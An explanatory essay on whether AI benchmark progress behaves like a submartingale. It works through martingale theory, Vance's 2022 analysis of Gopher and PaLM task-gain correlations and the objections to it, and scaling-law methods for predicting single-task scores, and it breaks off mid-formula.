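# Are AI capability gains a submartingale? Predictable trends and unpredictable jumps

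## What would it mean for AI progress to be a submartingale?

AI developers measure progress by scoring models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. Most scores have risen over the years, partly because of model scale, meaning the number of adjustable parameters in a model and the amount of computing used to train it. The frontier is the best score that any model has reached by a given date. Frontiers have clearly moved up, but it is harder to say how much of the next move is predictable.

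In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), Alyssa Vance looked at published results for several language models and found roughly zero correlation between one improvement on a task and the next. She had expected models to keep improving fast on tasks where they had recently improved fast, because she assumed that some tasks are easy for AI and others hard. She asked whether task performance might be a type of submartingale, like a stock market index that rises over the years although "each particular movement is intrinsically unpredictable". She also compared it to company profits, where, by her account of the literature, recent fast growth doesn't help predict future growth.

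A submartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given present information, is at least its present value. Vance's sentence requires much more than this modest property, and the main task is to separate those requirements.

### Share prices and company profits

In *Efficient Capital Markets*, a survey of research on whether share prices reflect what investors know, Fama (1970) assumed that, given current information, the expected price of a share next period is never below its price today. Under this assumption, a mechanical rule that uses the same information to move money between a share and cash cannot have a higher expected return than holding the share, because whenever the rule holds cash, it gives up an expected return of zero or more. Fama reviewed tests of rules that buy after a rise of a set percentage and sell after a fall of the same percentage. Rules that reacted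 to very small moves, around 1%, did beat holding the share, but even the lowest trading fees wiped out the gain. He also reported that the daily price changes of thirty large American companies between about 1957 and 1962 had an average correlation of only 0.026 with the previous day's change.

Trading explains why share prices would behave like this. If enough buyers think a price is too low, their buying pushes it up until the expected bargain is gone. A small upward drift (the average step per unit of time) remains, which, as Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* explains, compensates investors who dislike risk. Benchmark scores have no similar mechanism. A laboratory that foresees a ten-point gain on a mathematics test does not make the gain disappear by preparing for it. So AI progress could follow the same pattern as a stock index, but the market mechanism gives no reason to expect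 that it does. If steps in capability are unpredictable today, a better theory of training might make them more predictable.

The comparison with companies needs a correction, because past growth helps predict their sales growth but has next to no predictive power for their profit growth. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) followed American listed companies from 1951 to 1998 and counted how many grew faster than the median company in each of five consecutive years. If each year were an independent coin toss, 3.1% would have done so. The actual figure was 3.0% for earnings and 6.3% for sales. Chan and colleagues suggest that this is because shifts in customer demand tend to last, while competition erodes unusual profits. If the comparison carries over to AI, how well past gains predict future ones will probably depend on what the benchmark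 measures.

The two comparisons also differ in how much they aggregate. Companies resemble individual tasks, in that there are many of them and each is observed a few times. An index averages over many shares, so it resembles an average over many tasks. An index can be fairly steady even if the individual companies are unpredictable.

### Martingales, submartingales and Doob's decomposition

Write $X_n$ for the score at the $n$-th observation and $F_n$ for all the information available at that point. In the standard definitions, which Rinaldo (2018), in *Martingales*, sets out in lecture notes for a probability course, the process is a martingale if

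$$E[X_{n+1} \mid F_n] = X_n$$

at every $n$, and a submartingale if

$$E[X_{n+1} \mid F_n] \ge X_n.$$

(Both also require finite expected values, which any percentage score has.)

Suppose the latest model scores 50. If the next one is equally likely to score 46 or 54, its expected score is 50, and the step fits a martingale. If it is equally likely to score 48 or 56, its expected score is 52, and the step fits a submartingale, even though the score falls half the time. The step also fits a submartingale if the next model has a 90% chance of gaining nothing and a 10% chance of gaining 20 points, since the expected gain is again 2 points. This case is closer to what people mean by jumps, which are steps much larger than the trend led them to expect. The inequality has to hold after every possible history, including those in which the last model did unusually well.

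A theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob turns "predictable trend, unpredictable jumps" into an exact statement. Every step is the sum of two pieces:

$$X_{n+1}-X_n = \big(E[X_{n+1}\mid F_n]-X_n\big) + \big(X_{n+1}-E[X_{n+1}\mid F_n]\big).$$

The first bracket is the drift of that step, and a forecaster who holds the information $F_n$ knows it before the step happens. The second bracket is the shock, whose expected value is zero. Adding up the first brackets gives a predictable process $A_n$ that starts at zero. Adding the second brackets to the starting score gives a martingale $M_n$. Then $X_n = M_n + A_n$, no other split of this kind exists, and the process is a submartingale exactly when $A_n$ never decreases. Here is the bookkeeping for four invented scores:

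| Score $X$ | Expected gain before the step | Actual gain | Shock | Predictable part $A$ | Martingale part $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | – | – | 0 | 50 |
| 56 | +2 | +6 | +4 | 2 | 54 |
| 57 | +3 | +1 | −2 | 5 | 52 |
| 63 | +1 | +6 | +5 | 6 | 57 |

"Predictable" here means predictable one step ahead. The successive expected gains in the table were 2, 3 and 1, but a forecaster at the start might not have foreseen the 3 or the 1. A process can therefore be a submartingale without having a trend that anyone could extend over a decade.

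"Unpredictable" also has a narrow meaning here. The shock has an expected value of zero, but people may already know its likely size. In the nine-in-ten example, everyone knows that the next model will gain either nothing or 20 points, and knows the odds of each, but not which will happen.

### Why the bare claim is too weak to test

Any process with finite expected values splits into a martingale and a predictable part. Calling the process a submartingale adds only the claim that the predictable part never decreases. This is true by construction for the series people most often plot, the best score so far. That score cannot fall, so its expected next value is at least its present value, regardless of how new models perform.

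The best roll of a die so far is a submartingale, even though the die never improves. Its expected value is 3.5 after one roll, about 4.5 after two and about 5.0 after three, with smaller gains as the rolls continue. A laboratory that repeatedly trained the same model with different random starting values, and published only its record score, would produce the same kind of curve. A rising frontier is therefore not evidence for the submartingale claim by itself, but the scores of successive models, including the disappointing ones, can be.

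Calling progress a submartingale also leaves open the question that interested Vance most, whether one step helps predict the next. Suppose the expected gain is 6 points after a large step and 2 after a small one. Large steps then tend to follow large steps, which is momentum. If the expected gain is instead 1 point after a large step and 4 after a small one, the process shows reversion. Both processes are submartingales because their expected gains are always positive. Similarly, in Fama's general model of investment returns, only the part of a return that investors did not expect has to be unpredictable. The expected part may depend on the previous return, so successive returns may be correlated.

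The claim does rule out cases where the best forecast for the next score is lower than the current score. This can happen with successive models. If the last model scored well because of a lucky training run, its successor may well do worse.

### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Most benchmark scores are percentages, so they cannot exceed 100, and a submartingale that stays below a fixed ceiling must converge, with probability one, to some final value. Sagitov (2013) proves this in *Martingales*, another set of lecture notes, by counting how often the process can climb through a given band. The expected number of climbs from below $a$ to above $b$ is at most the expected excess over $a$ at the end (counting any shortfall as zero), divided by $b-a$. For a percentage score and the band from 60 to 70, that is at most $(100-60)/10 = 4$, so the score will on average make no more than four such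 climbs, however many models developers release. The same reasoning applies to every band, so the score cannot keep rising and falling across any of them forever, and because it has a ceiling it cannot grow without limit, so it must converge.

The benchmark score need not settle at 100%. But a score that settles can move by more than one point only finitely many times, and its drift must also shrink toward zero. A benchmark at 50% has at most 50 points of expected gain left across all future models, so a constant drift of 2 points per model could last for at most 25 models.

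Unlimited growth therefore requires a scale with no maximum. One option is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2, 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9. A test with a hundred questions still has a highest finite score, at 99 correct answers, because the logit of a perfect score is infinite. Another option is the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A third is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

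A nonlinear change of scale can create or destroy the submartingale property, because the expected value of the rescaled score is generally different from the rescaled expected value. In both rows below, the next model has two equally likely results.

| Present value | Possible next values | Expected change, original scale | Expected change, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of 60 minutes | 15 or 120 minutes | +7.5 minutes | −0.5 doublings (logarithm) |
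| Accuracy of 90% | 80% or 98% | −1 point | +0.44 (logit) |

The first process drifts upward in minutes and downward in doublings, and the second does the opposite. Rinaldo gives part of the general rule, which is that applying a convex function (one that curves upward, like the exponential) to a martingale produces a submartingale. So if a time horizon were equally likely to halve or double at each step, its logarithm would have no drift, but its expected value in minutes would rise by a quarter each time.

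Finance has the same problem. Fama notes that if percentage returns have the same distribution over time, price changes cannot, because their size depends on the price level. Finance researchers commonly work with the logarithm of price. AI has no such settled convention, and no existing scale has been shown to have units that represent equal amounts of capability throughout its range. If the next model will probably score higher, that stays true under any rescaling that preserves order, but the claim that its expected score is higher can become false. A claim about drift therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies a scale.

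### Shocks that last and shocks that fade

Two simple models share the same average growth and disagree about what happens after a jump. In a random walk with drift, each score is the previous score plus a constant drift $d$ and an independent shock $\varepsilon$ with expected value zero:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n + d + \varepsilon_{n+1}.$$

In a trend-stationary process, the scores scatter around a fixed line:

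$$X_n = a + dn + \varepsilon_n.$$

In this example the scatter lasts for one step, though in general it may take several to die down. Both start at 100 on an unbounded index, have a drift of 3 per step, and receive a single shock of +9 at the first step.

| Step | No shock | Random walk with drift | Trend-stationary | Best so far, trend-stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
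| 1 | 103 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | 106 | 115 | 106 | 112 |
| 3 | 109 | 118 | 109 | 112 |
| 4 | 112 | 121 | 112 | 112 |
| 5 | 115 | 124 | 115 | 115 |

The random walk keeps all nine points and stays permanently three steps ahead of schedule. The trend-stationary process returns to its trend line one step after the shock. The last column shows the highest value the trend-stationary process has reached so far. In that column, the temporary shock looks like a breakthrough followed by a plateau, and an observer who saw nothing else could easily conclude that progress had stalled.

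The random walk with drift is the simplest case of Doob's decomposition. Its predictable part is the straight line $dn$, and its martingale part is the starting value plus the running sum of the shocks. The trend-stationary process is often not a submartingale. After a shock of $\varepsilon_n$, its expected next step is $d - \varepsilon_n$, which is negative whenever the last shock was larger than the drift. In the table, the expected next step is $3 - 9 = -6$. So progress that always returns to its trend line can fail Vance's definition, even though the much more erratic random walk with drift meets it.

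Real AI capability series probably contain both lasting and temporary shocks. A new training method that every later model inherits should have a lasting effect. The gain from a lucky training run should fade. The gain from releasing a model a few months early should also fade, because the trend catches up with it.

### Unpredictable to whom?

Every definition so far depends on $F_n$, the information in hand, so the same scores can meet a definition under one $F_n$ and fail it under another. Fama sorted tests of share prices by whether they used only past prices, all public information, or also what insiders know. For AI, the corresponding sets would start with past scores on a benchmark, adding public facts such as research papers and the size of planned training runs, and then a developer's private results. A step that looks like a pure shock to someone with only old scores may have been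 expected by an engineer who tested the finished model last week.

If the people who know most can't foresee shocks, people who know less can't either. But even if past scores don't predict the next one, a forecaster with better information might still be able to predict it.

Even within a given set of information, zero correlation between moves does not make a series unpredictable. Fama gives a counterexample in which every move is +1 or −1. The first two moves are independent, with even odds. The third is +1 if the first two match and −1 if they differ. Any two of the three moves are uncorrelated, but the first two together determine the third. A forecaster who compared moves only in pairs would wrongly conclude that the series was unpredictable.

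Martingale theory also applies to forecasts. Suppose someone states, each month, the expected value of a particular benchmark score at the end of 2030. The score may have strong upward drift, but if the forecaster uses all the information available at each date, the forecasts form a martingale, so the expected value of the next revision is zero. Rinaldo includes the short proof. Vance began from the observation that new models keep surprising people. If the surprises are nearly always upward, they are not shocks in Doob's sense, since those average zero. More likely, the forecasters set the drift too low.

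### Three claims that data can test

Vance's comparison with a stock index suggests three claims. Each requires choosing a scale, a set of information and the unit of a step (a model release, a month or a tenfold increase in computing).

1. **Positive drift.** The average of $X_{n+1}-X_n$ is above zero, measured on successive models and not on the best score so far.
2. **Steps uncorrelated with earlier steps.** The correlation between $X_{n+1}-X_n$ and each earlier step is zero. A positive correlation between neighbouring steps indicates momentum and a negative one reversion. Past steps keep one use even if the claim is true, because their average is still the best available estimate of the drift.
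3. **Lasting shocks.** A shock of nine points today raises the forecast for the distant future by nine points. In a trend-stationary process it raises that forecast by nothing.

A random walk with positive drift satisfies all of them, but other series can satisfy some and not others. With momentum, shocks last and even grow, but the second claim fails. The second and third are hardest to tell apart when shocks fade slowly. If a shock vanishes after one step, as in the table above, neighbouring steps have a correlation of −0.5, which is easy to detect. If it shrinks by a tenth at every step, more than half of it is gone after seven steps, yet the correlation between neighbouring steps is only −0.05. Distinguishing that from zero by the usual margin of two standard errors takes about 1,600 observations. Fama had between 1,200 and 1,700 daily prices for each company. No benchmark has a comparable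 number of successive frontier models, so a test of the third claim has to follow individual jumps over many later models and measure how much of each remains.

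## What did the 2022 comparison of language models show?

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* compared three models of different sizes at a time. For each task, Vance calculated the gain from the small model to the medium one and from the medium one to the large one. She plotted each task's later gain against its earlier one and fitted a line. If some tasks are easy for AI and others hard, tasks with large early gains should also have large later gains, so the correlation should be clearly positive.

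Her main data came from Gopher, a family of language models built by the laboratory DeepMind. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, lists per-task scores for versions with up to 280 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of the same data. The tasks belong to two collections. BIG-bench is a varied set of puzzles and language tests, of which the Gopher team used 62. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Here are the scores on five of the BIG-bench tasks, in percent:

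| Task | 417 million | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | Earlier gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 27 | 53 | 94 | +26 | +41 |
| Intent recognition | 36 | 67 | 89 | +31 | +22 |
| Formal fallacies | 50 | 51 | 51 | +1 | 0 |
| Riddle sense | 34 | 23 | 68 | −11 | +45 |
| GRE reading comprehension | 27 | 50 | 27 | +23 | −23 |

The results on general knowledge, intent recognition and formal fallacies fit the idea that some tasks are easy and others hard, but those on riddle sense and GRE reading comprehension contradict it. Across all tasks, Vance found a correlation of about zero on both BIG-bench and MMLU.

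She then asked whether tasks that had improved quickly up to Gopher kept improving from Gopher to Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, and again found no relationship. For PaLM, a Google model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the earlier gain explained about 4% of the variation in the later one (R² = 0.04, a correlation of about 0.2). The results were similar for another 30 language tasks with PaLM scores. A reader named Tamay pointed out that the correlation turns negative among the smallest Gopher models.

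Recomputing the Gopher and Chinchilla correlations from the published scores gives roughly the following values. The PaLM figure is Vance's.

| Tasks | Earlier gain | Later gain | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench, 62 tasks | Gopher 417M to 7.1B | 7.1B to 280B | +0.15 |
| MMLU, 46 subjects | Gopher 417M to 7.1B | 7.1B to 280B | 0.0 |
| BIG-bench, 62 tasks | Gopher 7.1B to 280B | Gopher to Chinchilla | 0.0 |
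| MMLU, 57 subjects | Gopher 7.1B to 280B | Gopher to Chinchilla | +0.2 |
| BIG-bench | PaLM 8B to 62B | 62B to 540B | about 0.2 |
| BIG-bench, 62 tasks | Gopher 417M to 1.4B | 1.4B to 7.1B | −0.1 |
| MMLU, 46 subjects | Gopher 417M to 1.4B | 1.4B to 7.1B | −0.6 |

So Vance's claim of "exactly zero predictive power" is a slight exaggeration, but the correlations are small everywhere except among the smallest models on MMLU.

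### Different tasks, not a frontier over time

The comparison tests whether the tasks that gained most from one increase in model size also gained most from the next. It doesn't track frontier models over time, because the Gopher models all appeared in one paper.

A correlation across tasks also doesn't depend on the average gain. Gopher's MMLU average rose from 29.5% at 7.1 billion parameters to 60.0% at 280 billion, but the correlation would be the same if every subject's gain were smaller by the same number of points. The result therefore doesn't show whether drift is positive.

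The comparison is also only an indirect test of whether steps within a series are uncorrelated. Suppose every task follows a random walk with drift, but some tasks have a larger drift than others. Each task's shocks are independent, as that model requires, yet the correlation across tasks is positive because the tasks with larger drift keep improving faster. A positive result would have shown that drifts differ between tasks, which is compatible with a random walk with drift.

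According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained with the same amount of computing on about four times as much data. It improved on Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but the subjects that had gained most from increased model size were often not the ones that gained most with Chinchilla. American history had gained 51 points between the two larger Gopher models and gained 4 more with Chinchilla, while high-school mathematics gained 1 point and then 8. The weak correlation between the two sets of gains might mean that progress is erratic, or only that extra data helps with different things than extra parameters do.

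### What correlation should the data show?

A zero is hard to interpret without knowing what the correlation would be under different assumptions. Let $G$ be how much faster or slower than average a task improves at every step, $U$ a lasting shock to that task at one particular step, and $E$ the measurement noise in one score. With $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the average gains,

$$\text{earlier gain} = m_1 + G + U_1 + E_1 - E_0,$$
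$$\text{later gain} = m_2 + G + U_2 + E_2 - E_1.$$

The medium model's noise, $E_1$, appears in both lines with opposite signs. If that model got lucky on a task, the earlier gain looks too large and the later gain too small. Call the variances of $G$, $U$ and $E$ across tasks $g^2$, $u^2$ and $e^2$. If all these terms are independent and the two steps are of equal size, the gains share a covariance of $g^2 - e^2$, and each has a variance of $g^2 + u^2 + 2e^2$. The correlation is therefore

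$$r = \frac{g^2 - e^2}{g^2 + u^2 + 2e^2}.$$

The following cases use typical sizes (standard deviations) in percentage points:

| Case | Slopes $g$ | Shocks $u$ | Noise $e$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0 | 0 | 5 | −0.50 |
| Slopes and noise cancel | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Large shocks swamp both | 5 | 15 | 3 | +0.06 |
| Slopes dominate | 10 | 0 | 3 | +0.77 |

The large-shock case is the closest to Vance's submartingale. The cancelling case looks almost identical in the data, even though every task in it improves at its own steady rate and only the measurement is poor. Better measurement would distinguish the two cases. Without noise, the correlation would rise from 0 to 1 in the cancelling case, but only from 0.06 to 0.10 in the large-shock case.

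The two effects only need to cancel approximately to be consistent with a measured correlation of zero. Vance thought it unlikely that they would cancel exactly every time, but with about 60 independent tasks, that measurement has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.25. Even without shocks, the correlation given by the formula stays within that interval whenever the typical slope difference is between about 0.6 and 1.4 times the typical noise. If noise is around 5 points, that means slope differences of about 3 to 7 points. Shocks widen this range further.

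### How noisy were the scores?

The writer Gwern raised noise as one of several objections in the discussion under Vance's post. The same model would get a different score on a second set of questions about the same topic, or if it were trained again with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training).

A model that can answer half of all possible questions on a topic will score about 50% on a 100-question test, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points, from the draw of questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced MMLU, gives 100 questions as the minimum for a subject. Both models answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises both scores, which cancels some, but not all, of the error in the gain.

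Some BIG-bench tests seem to be much shorter. All six Gopher scores on GRE reading comprehension are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and an error of about 11 points. The rise in scores from 27% to 50% and the fall back to 27% could easily be luck, especially since Chinchilla scored 53%. Leaving out this task raises the BIG-bench correlation from 0.15 to 0.26.

Noise from training is harder to estimate. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once, because of the cost. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model) with different seeds, and the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. Gopher's training was of a different kind, so the figure may not apply to it, but the result suggests that an error estimate based only on the number of questions is too small.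 Scores can also vary when a single finished model is tested repeatedly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy on a 30-question mathematics test varied by up to 15 points between evaluation seeds. Gopher's scores on these tasks don't vary in this way, because the team took the option the model gave the highest probability instead of sampling an answer at random.

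Vance replied that heavy noise should make the correlation negative, as it does among the smallest models. She also simulated 60 tasks with varying ratios of slope differences to noise and seldom got a correlation of exactly zero. Her reply rules out pure noise when steps are equal in size, because the formula then gives a correlation of −0.5. But her simulation, as she describes it, varied only slopes and noise, not the lasting shocks that her hypothesis depends on. Another commenter answered that if noise alone makes the correlation negative, a correlation near zero means there was just enough signal to offset the noise.

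A rough estimate of that signal is possible. Noise lowers the covariance between the gains by $e^2$ and raises each variance by $2e^2$, and simple arithmetic reverses both effects for any assumed noise level. On BIG-bench the earlier gains have a standard deviation of 9.1 points across tasks and the later gains 14.4, which leads to these corrected values:

| Assumed noise in each score | Implied correlation between the real gains |
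|---|---|
| none | 0.15 |
| 3 points | 0.26 |
| 4 points | 0.38 |
| 5 points | 0.63 |

These numbers are unreliable because noise differs between tasks and the measured covariance is uncertain. Still, 5 points of noise is plausible for a mix of long and short tests, and at that level past gains would predict future gains fairly well if the tests measured both accurately.

A direct estimate of $e$ would help a lot, and it might not require training each model many times. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that, across benchmarks, the variation among the last few saved versions of a model from a single run correlated closely with the variation caused by random starting values and by the order of the training data (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Developers can therefore probably get a usable noise estimate from runs they have already completed.

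### Small models that were mostly guessing

Several commenters pointed out that the smaller Gopher models could barely do the tasks. Gopher's MMLU average was 25.7% at 417 million parameters, 27.3% at 1.4 billion and 29.5% at 7.1 billion, against 25% for guessing. So the gain from a small to a medium model was mostly a difference between two sets of guesses. A test with scores near chance can also look more stable without being more reliable because, as *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) notes, the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is largest at 50% accuracy. On 100 questions, the sampling error is 4.3 percentage points at 25% accuracy and 5 points at 50%.

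Vance's answer was again that guessing should produce a negative correlation. Among the smallest models on MMLU it did, and the value of −0.6 is statistically compatible with the −0.5 that the formula gives for pure noise. But in her main comparison the steps were very unequal. Across MMLU subjects, the gains up to 7.1 billion parameters have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the gains from there to 280 billion about 16. Suppose the earlier gains were nothing but noise, which would mean $e^2 \approx 18.6$. The expected correlation is then

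$$\frac{-18.6}{6.1 \times 15.7} \approx -0.19,$$

because the large real gains in the later step dilute the effect of the noise. A true value of −0.19 could easily produce a measured value of zero with 46 subjects. One commenter made the same argument in words, saying that reversion should not clearly dominate a step as large as the one from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters. So the MMLU result for Gopher has very little to say about whether real gains persist.

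Vance also reported that the 400-million and 7-billion models differed clearly overall (p = 6 × 10⁻⁷). This shows that the larger model was better on average, but not which of its gains on individual tasks were real.

PaLM is a fairer test, because its smallest version already had 8 billion parameters. One commenter thought both sets of PaLM results looked positively correlated, especially in logits or error rates. One might expect a correlation of 0.2 if less guessing made the signal slightly easier to detect, but a correlation that small can't be distinguished from chance with so few tasks.

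### Percentages, logits and log-error

Gwern also objected to measuring gains in percentage points, which compress differences near 0% and 100%. Vance repeated the Gopher analysis with logits and still got zero. For MMLU, she first subtracted 14 points, the lowest score of any model on any task, to reduce the effect of the guessing floor. This made no difference either. She didn't think ceilings mattered much, because few scores were above 90%. Another commenter adjusted the logit on PaLM's language tasks to run between a floor of 13% and a ceiling of 95%, and found slightly more predictive power, though it was still "confusingly low".

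One commenter suggested using log-error instead, which is the logarithm of the share of wrong answers. On this scale, going from 80% to 90% correct is the same gain as going from 90% to 95%, since both halve the errors. The commenter argued that log-error fits research on scaling laws better, and found that it gave a tighter relationship for Gopher, particularly among the smaller models. Vance asked whether this was due to the logarithm or to small models reverting to their average after random differences. The commenter then found a large correlation without the logarithm too, which favours Vance's explanation of reversion to the average.

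Changing the scale was unlikely to improve the Gopher comparison much. Most of the small models' MMLU scores lie between 20% and 40% correct, where logits and log-error are both nearly linear in accuracy, so they stretch the noise and the signal by nearly the same amount. The choice of scale would matter much more for models with scores near 90%.

### Staggered S-curves

Several commenters thought that the correlation could be near zero without much noise. On their account, each task follows an S-curve, in which scores stay flat while models are too small, climb quickly over some range of sizes, and then level off. Different tasks start climbing at different sizes. One commenter worked through every path that a task could take across three models, with "floundering", "learning" and "plateau" as the possible states:

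| Small model | Medium model | Large model | Effect on the correlation, according to the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| floundering | floundering | floundering | slightly negative |
| floundering | floundering | learning | none |
| floundering | floundering | plateau | none |
| floundering | learning | learning | positive |
| floundering | learning | plateau | positive |
| floundering | plateau | plateau | none |
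| learning | learning | learning | positive |
| learning | learning | plateau | positive |
| learning | plateau | plateau | none |
| plateau | plateau | plateau | slightly negative |

If a task rarely takes more than a hundredfold increase in model size to go from floundering to plateau, few tasks will be in the learning state for two of the three models. That removes three of the four positive paths, leaving one positive, four neutral and two slightly negative paths. The commenter expected these to average out to about zero.

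The table is flawed because it assigns a correlation to each path, when a correlation depends on the whole mix of tasks. Suppose a quarter of tasks jump by 40 points in the earlier step only, another quarter do so in the later step only, and the rest don't move. The table counts each of these paths as neutral or slightly negative, but the correlation across the mix is −1/3, because no task jumps twice. For the correlation to be zero, some tasks must improve in both steps. Another commenter started from noiseless S-curves with random starting points and steepness, and concluded that the correlation could be positive or negative depending on the values chosen. S-curves are therefore compatible with Vance's result but don't predict it.

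Vance replied that if tasks were levelling off at 100%, switching to logits should have changed the answer. That argument holds for a curve that runs from 0% to 100%. But on a task where guessing scores 25% and the best possible model scores 80%, the curve is still bent after the conversion, so her re-run doesn't rule out S-curves of that kind.

If performance on each task follows an S-curve, a leap may look unpredictable only because the tested models are so far apart in size. Someone who tested many sizes in between could see performance on a task start to climb and forecast the rest, though the commenter noted that people outside the laboratories usually lack such data. The commenter also took the near-zero correlation as evidence for a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from weak to extremely capable, because doing a task at all would require almost as large a model as doing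 it very well. That inference holds only if S-curves, rather than noise, explain the near-zero correlation, and these data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### How many observations are there?

Gwern's remaining objection was that Vance had only one observation, rather than 62, because every dot comes from the same set of models. Splitting the tasks into single questions would produce many thousands of dots without adding any information about how models differ. Vance answered that tasks are not arbitrary groups, because questions within a task are much more alike than questions from different tasks. This is a good reason to use tasks as the unit, but it doesn't make the task scores independent. If the 280-billion-parameter model happened to learn facts unusually well, its scores on history, law and medicine would all rise.

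*Scaling Language Models* reports this sort of clustering. Some of the largest benefits of size were in medicine, science and the humanities, while those in mathematics and logic were smaller. The ±0.25 interval assumes independence, so the real uncertainty is larger. If 60 tasks carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would be about ±0.44. The comparisons in the table of correlations also overlap, because four of them include the step from Gopher's 7.1 to 280 billion parameters. Vance was struck that the correlation was near zero every time, but she had fewer separate results than it seems.

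Gwern added that models only about ten times apart in size reveal little, because scaling relationships show up over many orders of magnitude. Successive Gopher models were about 17 and 39 times apart in size, and successive PaLM models about 8 and 9 times. Vance's reply did not address this point. Wider gaps would make real gains larger relative to the noise, but narrower gaps would make it easier to observe S-curves partway through their rise, so a good test needs many sizes spread over a wide range.

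### What the result supports

The practical part of Vance's claim still holds despite these objections. In 2022, knowing how much the previous model had improved on a single task would barely have helped someone forecast the next model's score on it. Even a correlation of 0.25, near the top of the usual interval, would reduce the typical forecast error by only about 3%. This is true whether the weak correlation is due to noise, S-curves or real shocks, because the forecaster has only the existing scores to work with.

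Her suggestion that each movement is intrinsically unpredictable has much weaker support. She tested only one predictor, the previous gain, on a few groups of models, and several of the medium-sized models scored close to chance. Either large, lasting shocks or steady task-specific progress that short tests measure badly would produce her numbers. Choosing between these explanations requires models at many closely spaced sizes, longer tests, and an estimate of how much scores change when a developer repeats the same training run.

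## How well can performance on a single task be predicted?

Vance had only the published scores of a few models. A developer about to train a large model can get much more information by first training many small models with the same recipe and inspecting the probabilities they assign to each answer. This extra information should help a lot if gains on single tasks only look unpredictable to outsiders with few data points, but not much if the gains are unpredictable in themselves.

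### From computing to loss, and from loss to a score

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The loss measures how badly they do this, as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size and training data, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to such a trend. Two-stage prediction uses a scaling law to predict the loss from size and data, then predicts the task score from the loss.

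Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on multiple-choice tasks. They used a separate loss for each task, based on the probability of the correct answer. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, their two formulas are

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b.$$

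$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second formula is an S-curve that rises as the loss falls. Every letter except $L$, $N$ and $D$ is a constant fitted separately for each task.

The team fitted the formulas to a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then predicted the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The ladder took less than 1% of the computing used for the two targets. Here are the results for the 7-billion model, in percent correct:

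| Task | Largest ladder model (approximate) | Predicted | Actual | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36 | 48.4 | 49.0 | +0.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77 | 81.2 | 82.0 | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 64 | 82.5 | 81.3 | −1.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 52 | 58.7 | 59.9 | +1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64 | 75.7 | 72.6 | −3.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 38 | 44.2 | 49.4 | +5.2 |
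| ARC-Easy (school science) | 70 | 76.6 | 84.6 | +8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40 | 51.5 | 61.9 | +10.4 |

The ladder scores are derived from noise statistics in the paper and could be off by about three points. The average gain was about 12 points, and the predictions missed by 3.8 points on average (4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model). That is a good result for a target model trained with about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder model.

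The method is less impressive at telling tasks apart. Adding the average gain of 12 points to every task would have missed by only about 4 points, though this requires knowing the average in advance. Much of the method's success therefore comes from predicting how far scores rise in general. The correlation between predicted and actual gains is about 0.6, well above Vance's near-zero correlations between successive gains, but with eight tasks the uncertainty range includes zero.

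Bhagia and colleagues suggest that forecasters can use noise in the task loss to identify tasks on which performance will be hard to predict. They measured how much the loss varied over the last ten saved versions of the largest ladder model. Across ten tasks, including two they had left out of the main test, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second stage. But most of this correlation is due to one task, Winogrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.3.

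Errors from the two stages can also add up. On both ARC tasks, the first stage predicted too high a loss and the second predicted too low an accuracy for a given loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from training computing $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

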